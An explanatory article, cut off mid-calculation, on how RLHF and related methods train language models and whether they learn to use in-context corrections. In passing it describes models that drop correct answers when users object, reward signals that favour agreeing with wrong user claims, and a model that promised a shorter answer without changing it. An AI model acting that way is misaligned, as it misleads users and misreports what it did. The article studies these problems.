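# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and whether models trained on it learn to respond to feedback in dialogue

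## How models are trained on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. People compare answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and most chat assistants since then have been trained with some form of it.

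RLHF uses people's judgements to change a model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what a neural network does with its input. Users of a finished chatbot also give feedback, such as telling it that an answer is wrong or far too long, but this doesn't change the weights. It only adds to the text from which the model computes its next reply. Whether training on people's judgements also teaches a model to act on corrections in conversation is an empirical question.

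### Pretraining and example replies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights to make the tokens that actually follow more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which two models received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then with text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tulu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute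 for AI built on the same base model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Post-training is everything developers do to a model's weights after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example conversations. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the tokens in the reply count toward the objective. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose training method became the template for later models. The team hired about 40 contractors and trained the model on their written replies, in a dataset of about 13,000 prompts.

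SFT has two drawbacks. Someone has to write a good answer, which is often harder than recognizing one. The training objective also treats every departure from the example alike. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Comparisons between answers avoid both problems.

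### Comparisons and the reward model

At this stage the fine-tuned model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a labeller ranks them by quality. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine replies at a time, and each ranking breaks down into pairs (six pairs for four replies, 36 for nine). The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

The pairs serve to train a reward model. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which gave probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply together. To turn two such numbers into a prediction about people, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strength from pairwise contests. If replies A and B to a prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

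$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 11.5 and 10.5. A difference of 3 would give 0.95. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the preferred reply. When the model gives reply A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. In either case, training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose choices were not used in training. The models predicted about 70% of these labellers' preferences correctly, compared with 72% for the labellers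 they were trained on. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

### The policy update

Next, the language model is trained against the reward model. Researchers now call it the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives a probability to each possible action, which here is a whole reply. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In early work the algorithm was usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each change small. No person takes part in this loop. For InstructGPT, it used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and each episode consisted of one prompt and one reply.

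The policy does not simply maximize the score. Writing $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model it started from (normally the SFT model), $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a reply, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where the average runs over prompts from the dataset and replies from the policy. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Averaged over replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the number $\beta$ sets how much the distance costs. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain reply. The penalty is then 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, and a reply with a score of 1.5 is worth only 1.27.

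Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the replies similar to those in the reward model's training data. The second matters because a reward model only approximates people's judgement, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike that data.

It is possible to reach the same objective without a separate reward model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that for any reward function the best possible policy has a known form: it is the starting model with the probability of each reply multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then divided by a constant $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every reply that could exist. But the equation can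 run backwards, to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which is the same for both replies, cancels. This leaves a prediction of human preferences that depends only on the policy and its starting model. Developers can therefore apply the reward model's training procedure directly to the language model, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly get more weight, and without that weighting the text could degenerate. DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write new replies during training. "Preference optimization" is a convenient name for both methods.

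Lambert shows how this stage changes a model's answers in *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the textbook, by putting one question to the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after SFT and again after DPO. The SFT version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The DPO version gave similar information at greater length, with bold headings and numbered points. Lambert's explanation is that labellers on average like longer and more complete answers. A reward model learns its labellers' preferences, including those that come from bad habits rather than good judgement.

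### From video clips to chat

Researchers learned rewards from human comparisons in robotics and games before applying the method to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A reward model fitted to the answers then replaced the game's own score. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to specify with a handwritten reward.

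Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had trained only on examples. With InstructGPT, OpenAI then extended the method from a single task to whatever customers typed into its interface. Labellers preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

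A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described Anthropic's dialogue data. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any task or topic. At each of the model's turns, they saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. (In a separate set, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.) The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links. The interface also recorded how strongly workers preferred the chosen reply. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

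### What a labeller sees and what reaches the weights

A labeller reads the prompt and the replies in full, and may have a precise view of what is wrong, such as a date that is off by a year or a paragraph that ignores the question. Very little of this information reaches the reward model. The website that Stiennon and colleagues built for their labellers let them explain their decisions, and the researchers consulted these explanations when a pattern in the choices puzzled them. But the formula that trained the reward model used only the post, the two summaries and which summary the labeller preferred.

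A single comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a complete ranking of nine replies carries about 18. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, and discarded pairs that people found impossible to compare. A labeller who spots a factual error and one who dislikes bullet points can record the same preference, so whatever the reward model learns about their reasons must come from patterns across thousands of choices.

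The signal is still narrow at the next step, where the policy receives one number for an entire reply and no indication of which sentences raised or lowered it. The standard pipeline never gives the model written criticism of its replies, although that would be a natural thing to learn from. The feedback affects the model only by slightly shifting which replies are likely.

### Checkable answers and the recipes of 2025 and 2026

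Some tasks don't need human judgments of which answer is better, because a program can compare a mathematical solution with the known result or run code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), co-authored by Lambert, named training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that verifies the answer. In *DéjàQ* (2026), the reward is 1 or 0, minus the same KL penalty as before. A popular algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest of the group.

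*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists several side effects that accompany RLVR's gains in mathematics and code, including that models follow instructions less faithfully and less often decline to answer.

In Tulu 3, the new stage came last and was small, using about 10,000 prompts after SFT on roughly a million examples and preference optimization on roughly a million pairs. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, made it central to training. By Lambert's account, DeepSeek began with a relatively small set of worked reasoning examples and then ran RLVR until the scores stopped improving. It next fine-tuned on some 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with answers selected from the model's own output. Only the last stage used reward models for human preferences, along with further problems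 whose answers could be checked.

Recipes changed again in 2026. Several laboratories now train a set of specialist models, one for each domain, and combine them through on-policy distillation. A student model writes a reply, a specialist acting as teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point in that reply, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine such teachers, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. (In the experiments of later sections, "teacher" usually means a model that comments on a student's work in words.) *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a personal computer, which was trained with SFT, then distillation from a single larger model, then reinforcement learning. The last stage rewards, among other things, completing a task without oversharing the user's private information.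 The developers found that reinforcement learning worked better after distillation than directly after SFT.

Distillation gives a much denser signal than a labeller's choice because the model can learn from every token, but the signal comes from another model. Human comparisons are now only one part of training, which makes it harder to tell what RLHF does. When a chat model from 2026 behaves differently from its base model, the difference reflects all the training stages together. Only comparing versions from before and after the preference stage can show how much of that difference the human judgements produced.

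### Learning from the context

The text a language model is given can also change what it does, without any training. If a base model is given a list of English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, it will probably continue with the French. Its weights stay the same, but the model computes its probabilities from all the preceding text, known as the context, and a context full of translations makes a translation the likely continuation.

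In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning and tested it at scale on GPT-3. They gave the model an instruction, with or without worked examples, and did not change its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. Larger models tended to gain more from the examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognizes one from pretraining, so "learning" may be too strong a word for some of this.

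A conversation with a chatbot works in the same way. Each time the user sends a message, the software joins the whole exchange so far into one sequence, with markers to show who wrote what, and the model continues it. If the user asks "Are you sure about that?", the question becomes part of the context and can change the next reply. This effect disappears if the conversation is deleted.

In 2020, GPT-3 could use information in its context without any SFT or RLHF, so some of this ability comes from pretraining. Post-training can strengthen, redirect or weaken it.

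## Feedback that changes the weights and feedback that stays in the conversation

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty. A labeller who marks the reply down for this error when comparing two replies for the developer is giving training-time feedback, meaning any human or automated judgement that developers use to update a model's weights. A user who points out the error in a chat is giving in-context feedback, meaning a correction, complaint, hint or approval that the model reads as part of the conversation while its weights stay fixed.

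| | Training-time feedback | In-context feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | Labellers, reward models, programs that check answers, sometimes users | The user, a tool such as a compiler, another model |
| Usual form | A choice between replies, or a number | Free text, an error message, sometimes a number |
| What it changes | The weights | The text from which the model computes its next reply |
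| How long it lasts | Until later training overrides it | As long as it remains in the context |
| Whom it affects | Everyone who uses the updated model | The people in that conversation |

Feedback from the same source can be either kind. A compiler's error message is in-context feedback when a model reads it and fixes its code, and training-time feedback when a developer turns it into a reward. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, therefore sort methods by when the feedback takes effect and what it modifies, rather than by whether it comes from a person, a model or a tool, and they treat persistence as the key difference.

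In-context feedback can also be far more detailed than a labeller's choice, because the model receives the user's whole sentence, including which year was wrong and the correct one.

### Feedback responsiveness

Feedback responsiveness is how much in-context feedback changes a model's next reply, compared with what the model would have written without it. A different answer after a complaint doesn't by itself show that the model responded to the complaint, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random and a second attempt may differ from the first anyway.

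To make this exact, let $h$ be the conversation so far, including the model's first answer. Let $f$ be the feedback and $f_0$ a neutral message such as "Please answer again." Responsiveness is the distance between two probability distributions over the next reply:

$$D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h, f),\; \pi(\cdot \mid h, f_0)\big)$$

Often only one property of the reply matters, such as whether it is correct, so the difference between two probabilities is enough. Suppose a model that has failed a problem solves it 30% of the time after the neutral message $f_0$ and 45% of the time after a hint. The hint adds 15 percentage points, but a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 45 to it. The choice of $f_0$ also matters, since even "Please answer again" suggests that the first answer was wrong in some way.

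Responsiveness is useful when it is selective, meaning that the model changes an answer when the feedback is right and keeps it when the feedback is wrong. High responsiveness can be bad, as when a model abandons correct answers whenever a user objects.

Training a model on feedback doesn't guarantee that it will respond to feedback in a conversation. Suppose a model handles only one request, to suggest a dessert, and can answer only "apple pie" or "sorbet". Before training, it picks each half the time, whatever else the conversation contains. The reward is always 1 for apple pie and 0 for sorbet, and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1. By the formula for the best policy that underlies DPO, training multiplies the odds of apple pie by $e^{1/0.1}$, or about 22,000. The trained model recommends apple pie practically every time, even to a user who has just mentioned an apple allergy.

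This model's preference comes entirely from feedback, yet the model doesn't respond at all to feedback in the conversation. GPT-3, by contrast, could use information in its context without any training on human judgements. Real RLHF is less crude than the dessert example because the reward model takes the conversation as input and can give a low score to a reply that ignores an allergy. Whether it does so often enough to teach responsiveness depends on the training data and the objective.

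### Clicks, memories and delayed effects

Some kinds of feedback initially fit neither category. A thumbs-down click usually goes into the company's records and not into the conversation, so the model never reads it and the click can't affect the next reply. It becomes training-time feedback only if the developer later uses it to update the weights.

Some assistants have a memory feature that saves corrections, such as a preference for metric units, and inserts them into later conversations. This is still in-context feedback, although its effect may last for months and resemble that of training. The weights don't change, other users aren't affected, and deleting the saved note ends the effect. Tayal and colleagues also class memory as in-context feedback, and warn that poor notes carry mistakes into later conversations.

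*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a third case. Two leading commercial models had each explained at length why a statement about the price of a pencil followed from a pair of equations. The user then typed "be concise". One model shortened its explanation. The other said it would keep its responses concise but left the explanation unchanged.

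Both models responded under the counterfactual definition, since neither would have written its second reply without the request. Klissarov and colleagues count the promise as a failure because the user obviously wanted a shorter explanation. That seems right, but if the model's later answers become shorter, the request has had a delayed effect. Anyone measuring responsiveness therefore has to decide beforehand which change counts and at which turn it should appear.

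The same feedback can also guide a model within a conversation and later help change its weights. In an example from Tayal and colleagues, a coding agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises its work. Developers later collect its successful and failed attempts and fine-tune the model on them. The error messages are in-context feedback during the session and contribute to training-time feedback afterwards. Developers can collect users' corrections from chat logs and use them in a similar way.

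### Learning to learn

Training-time feedback can teach a model to use in-context feedback. The general technique is meta-learning, or learning to learn, and it has two loops. A slow outer loop changes the weights over many tasks. Within each task, a fast inner loop adapts the model's behaviour to what has happened so far, without changing the weights. If adapting well earns more reward, the outer loop can train the model to adapt better.

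Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, built such a system from a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. This state plays the role that the context plays in a language model. One of their test problems was the multi-armed bandit, in which a player faces several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out and tries to win as often as possible in a fixed number of pulls. The player has to try different machines to find a good one, but each pull on a bad machine leaves one fewer for the good one.

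The researchers gave the network its previous action and the resulting reward as inputs. The network kept its internal state while it faced the same set of machines and started with a blank state for each new set. The outer loop rewarded total winnings over the whole series of pulls. Because the best machine changed from one set to the next, the network had to use the rewards it was receiving to do well, rather than memorize one machine.

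With ten machines and 100 pulls, the trained network won 83.5 times on average, compared with 49.9 for random play and 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related problem. The network fell behind on longer problems, winning 438.9 times with 50 machines and 500 pulls, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, it matched that method's results, so the weakness lay in the outer loop's training algorithm, not the network's capacity.

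In another experiment, a network explored small, randomly generated mazes, with two attempts at each. Successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second. The network usually returned to the target it had found on the first attempt, but occasionally it lost track of the location and searched again.

In the same month, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) reported similar results from DeepMind. The researchers trained a network on 20,000 two-machine problems, froze its weights and tested it on 300 new ones. The network still improved within each problem and did better than two standard bandit algorithms. When the researchers removed the reward from its inputs, performance fell to chance. This is good evidence that the network was using the feedback and hadn't just learned better habits.

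Wang and colleagues also stress that the inner procedure can differ greatly from the algorithm that trained it. In one experiment, the two machines' chances of winning always added up to one, so a loss on one machine was evidence that the other was better. Standard bandit algorithms aren't designed to use this link, but a network can learn to use it if it is present throughout training.

All this requires episodes in which feedback arrives before a further attempt and that attempt counts towards the reward. If the episode ends after one answer, the policy never acts on feedback about that answer during training, so the reward can't favour acting on it well. Nor can it if there is a second attempt but only the first earns reward. Either setup may still produce a model that uses feedback, because pretraining supplies some of the ability, but the outer loop isn't training it.

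Even episodes with the right structure may not teach a model to use feedback. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, trained networks to choose between a safe option that always gave zero reward and an uncertain one whose average reward changed from episode to episode and was usually negative. When the uncertain option was rarely better, or its rewards were too noisy to judge in the time available, the networks learned to take the safe option every time, even in episodes where the uncertain one was better. The dessert model has the same fault because a fixed answer was good enough in training.

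Lange and Sprekeler then trained 1,000 networks on a borderline version of the task, where learning from experience was slightly better in theory. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, yet some learned to explore while others never chose the uncertain option. Whether a model learns from feedback can evidently vary even when the training setup is the same.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues later applied the idea to language models in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026). They rewarded models for success over repeated attempts at the same game and found large gains on games the models hadn't been trained on.

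### Can ordinary language models learn from a score?

Such training may be unnecessary if language models can already learn from rewards in their context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines in-context reinforcement learning as learning the right answer, through "(apparent) reinforcement learning", from a growing record of the model's own actions and rewards. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) found that models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters could learn classification tasks this way, but that the process was unstable and the models had fundamental limits in how they reasoned about their errors.

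Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested a very simple method on harder tasks without changing the model's weights. The model answers, and its answer receives a numerical score. The next prompt repeats the task and includes all earlier answers and their scores. The researchers alternated between asking for something completely different from the earlier attempts and asking for an answer that would score higher.

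One task was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts when it saw the scored history of its earlier attempts, and 49% when it made each attempt independently. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model criticizes its own work in words, reached 47% and 44%. In ScienceWorld, a text-based game about school science experiments, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini averaged 88 points out of 100 with the scored history, 83 with Self-Refine and 75 with independent attempts.

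These gains alone don't show that the model learned from the scores. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself by rating each step from 0 to 3 on whether it could still lead to 24. The feedback therefore contained no information from outside the model. The model also saw its old answers along with the scores, whereas in independent attempts it sees neither. To separate the two effects, Song and colleagues set every score to zero, and performance dropped.

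In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote abstracts for 30 scientific papers, given their titles. The score was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. After 200 rounds the model reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts and 0.45 and 0.46 for the self-criticism methods. The papers were published after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the abstracts, and the score was its main source of information about them. But the score doesn't penalize extra words, so longer abstracts could account for part of the gain.

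The researchers also examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier parts of the text influence the next token. The researchers randomly assigned high and low scores to the same answers. In 597 heads, attention to an answer varied with its score, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The scores clearly affected the model's computation, but this doesn't establish that they improved its answers.

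Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They kept the history of attempts but replaced the true rewards with random ones, removed them, or flipped them so that the worst attempts looked best. On two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, Qwen-3.5-9B did better with a history than without one, as in the earlier work. But it did almost as well with random rewards or none as with the true ones. Even with flipped rewards, it did much better than without a history.

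In these runs, each new answer depended on what came before, so the attempts in the history could differ between reward conditions. The researchers therefore also gave six models the same set of attempts under each condition, which produced 360 combinations of a model and a programming problem. In 213 of them, the history with true rewards didn't help. In 133 it helped, but no more than a history with random or flipped rewards. In the remaining 14, the improvement depended on the rewards being true.

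The history mainly encouraged repetition. Without it, 16.3% of the programs that Qwen-3.5-9B wrote matched one of the earlier attempts. When the model could see the attempts but no rewards, 34.3% did. Adding rewards made good attempts more likely and bad ones less likely, but this effect was at most about 14% as large as the effect of showing an attempt. When Kwon and colleagues marked every attempt as a failure, the share of repeats fell only from 30.5% to about 27%. Explicitly telling the model to try something different hardly changed that share.

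This experiment closely fits the definition of responsiveness because it varies only the feedback. It doesn't wholly refute the earlier claim, since the open models had at most 9 billion parameters, the proprietary ones were mid-range, and none of the tasks resembled the unseen abstracts, where the score could add more information. But for small and medium-sized models, most of the benefit seems to come from seeing earlier attempts rather than from knowing how good they were.

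Chat users rarely give scores, but when they complain, the rejected answer remains in the context, as it does in these experiments. If the finding carries over from code to conversation, leaving the old answer there makes the model more likely to repeat it, even after the user has called it wrong.

### When words are enough to learn from

A sentence can contain information about what went wrong, unlike a score of 3 out of 10. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which an agent can learn from verbal feedback alone. In this setup, the agent acts and receives a comment, but never sees the action's reward.

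The game of Battleship, one of their examples, makes the conditions easier to follow. The agent considers many hypotheses, here possible layouts of the enemy's ships, and the true layout must be among them. Three further conditions apply:

- Given any layout, the agent can work out how good each shot would be.
- Given a layout and a comment on a shot, the agent can check whether the two are consistent. A layout may pass this check and still be false.
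- The feedback is unbiased. It may be noisy, but on average no other layout fits the comments better than the true one.

The agent can then rule out layouts that conflict with the comments and choose its shots based on those that remain. Xu and colleagues proved that under these conditions their algorithm HELiX loses less and less per move compared with perfect play. They also note that learning is impossible if the feedback is unrelated to the reward.

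How quickly the agent can learn depends on what the comments contain. Suppose it must find a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $S$ options for each step. The researchers measured the difficulty of this problem under four kinds of feedback. The last column compares these expressions for five steps with ten options each. The numbers indicate scale and aren't exact counts of attempts.

| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows with | With $S = 10$, $L = 5$ |
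|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | a constant | 1 |

A bare "that's wrong" belongs in the top row, and feedback that points to the faulty line and supplies the fix belongs in the third. A model may therefore look unresponsive because the feedback contained very little information.

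The proofs concern an ideal agent. Xu and colleagues implemented HELiX with a real model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated several hypotheses and compared the possible moves under each. In Battleship and Minesweeper, this generally did better than having the model reason toward one move at a time. However, they are unsure whether current models can reliably propose plausible hypotheses from a history of interactions.

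In conversation, the third condition is the most likely to fail. A user who keeps insisting on a wrong answer gives biased feedback, which fits a false account of the problem better than the true one. An agent that relies on such feedback will move away from the right answer. Xu and colleagues observe that when feedback states the best action outright, language models often act on it without working out the rest of the problem. This saves effort when the user is right, but it leaves the model with no independent way to catch the user's mistakes.

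## Whether the training objective rewards taking up a correction

RLHF might teach a model to use corrections in conversation as a side effect. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The conversations in the training data include some in which a user corrects the model.
2. Labellers prefer replies that take up the correction to replies that ignore it.
3. The reward model learns this preference.
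4. The policy generalizes what it has learned to new corrections.

If all four conditions hold, training should make the model more responsive to feedback. When a training context already contains a wrong answer and the user's objection, the feedback comes before the rewarded attempt, as in the bandit experiments, although the wrong answer often comes from a different model.

### Corrections in preference data

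Many preference datasets can't contain a correction, because each example consists of one request and two replies. *Llama 2* (2023) reports turn counts for Meta's own comparisons and for the public datasets Meta added to them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports turn counts for a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports them for two Nvidia datasets.

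| Dataset | Size | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 1,038,480 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's summaries | 176,625 | 1.0 |
| Stanford's Reddit comparisons (SHP) | 74,882 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 243,329 | 1.3 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues | 122,387 | 3.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3.5 |
| Meta's own comparisons | 1,418,091 | 3.9 |

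The counts aren't fully comparable, since Chiang and colleagues give Anthropic's dialogues an average of 2.3 turns and Meta gives them 3.0, but the spread is clear. About 46% of the 2.9 million comparisons that Meta lists come from single-turn datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) uses an open mixture of about 796,000 comparisons. Anthropic's dialogues make up 14% of that mixture, and two datasets labelled as multi-turn make up less than 3%. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) also describes open post-training recipes as mostly single-turn.

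A user's second message doesn't always correct the model. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) annotated 223 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 models. Users told the model it was wrong and gave some information about the error in 18 cases, and said only that it was wrong in 13. They also rephrased a request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times and expressed approval 9 times. Explicit corrections appeared in at most 14% of these conversations. Only about a third of the million chats went beyond the first answer, so if the sample is typical, fewer than 5% of all chats contain an explicit correction.

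That may still be enough. One percent of Meta's comparisons would be 14,000 examples, slightly more than the number of prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning. The bigger problem may be that preference data contains few long conversations, where corrections are most common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) analyses WildChat, a set of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations average 2.54 turns, but in 83% of messages after the fifth turn, users try again and give feedback.

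Some corrections in the data may also no longer fit the answers they follow. The prompts in HelpSteer3-Preference come from real conversations with ChatGPT, but Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's earlier answers with answers from other models, and labellers saw only the replacements. If a user had asked for a loop to start at zero, the loop in the replacement answer might already do so. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a later version of the Arena website lets people continue a conversation after voting but passes it to a newly drawn pair of models, which then have to respond to complaints about other models' answers.

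### What labellers reward and what the policy learns

Labellers seem very likely to prefer a reply that takes up a correction. In Anthropic's dialogues, the worker who chose between the replies had also written the correction. This makes the preference likely but unreliable, because a worker who is wrong about a date will probably favour the reply that accepts the wrong date. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five other people judged each pair, and the guidelines encouraged them to search the web, so they had a better chance of noticing when the user was wrong.

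*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) identifies 41,787 examples in three preference datasets where a user makes a claim. Anthropic's dialogues have a larger share of valid claims, and Chatbot Arena contains more invalid ones. If labellers generally favour agreement with the user, they reward accuracy in some of these examples and error in others.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, test fairly directly whether a reward model takes users' complaints into account. They took 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user had complained about an answer. A stronger model then answered the original request twice, once from scratch and once after seeing the first answer and the complaint. A reward model compared the answers with and without access to the complaint.

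| Comparison | Wins when the complaint is visible | Wins when it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's rewrite against the original answer | 89% | 61% |
| Stronger model's rewrite against its answer from scratch | 48% | 19% |
| Original model's second reply against its first | 58% | 25% |

Showing the reward model the complaint raised the rewrite's win rate by around 30 percentage points in each comparison, so the model clearly used it. But the rewrite won only 48% of the time against an answer written without knowledge of the complaint. Some complaints may have been too vague to help, and the fresh answer may have fixed the problem by chance. Either way, a policy can often earn just as high a score by writing a generally better answer.

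Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with the company's labellers on 81% of the pairs in which they found one reply significantly better, but on only 55% of those in which they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Such a model is therefore more likely to learn to favour replies that take up a correction if labellers treat ignoring the correction as a serious failure.

The last step, from the training data to new corrections, is the least certain. Meta's early RLHF models tended to stop following an instruction from the start of a conversation, such as to answer briefly, after a few turns. To fix this, the developers had to create special training data by attaching the instruction to every user message, sampling replies from the model and then deleting the instruction from all messages except the first.

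Graf and colleagues measured how well single-turn training carries over to conversation. They gave a model the same request alone and at the end of a conversation with up to eight user messages, and had GPT-4.1 compare the two answers. If the model did equally well in both settings, the answer given in conversation would win 50% of the time. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it won 35.0% of the time after DPO on single-turn pairs. Adding 20,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations, some of which imitated dissatisfied users, raised this to 44.2%. The final requests made sense without the earlier messages, so the test doesn't measure whether models use corrections. The results do suggest that a model can learn to answer well in isolation without learning to do so in conversation. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) reports that models take up new feedback less well as a dialogue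 gets longer.

The argument is most convincing for obvious corrections early in a conversation, because these are easiest for labellers, the reward model and the policy to handle. How much trained models improve has to be measured directly.

### A worked example with true and false corrections

Suppose a model takes up a correction 20% of the time before RLHF. The reward for doing so is higher by 1, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that labellers prefer the reply that takes up the correction 73% of the time. The penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.5. As in the dessert example, the formula for the best policy gives the factor by which the odds grow, here $e^{1/0.5}$, or 7.39:

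$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times e^{1/0.5} = 0.25 \times 7.39 = 1.85, \qquad \frac{1.85}{1 + 1.85} \approx 0.65$$

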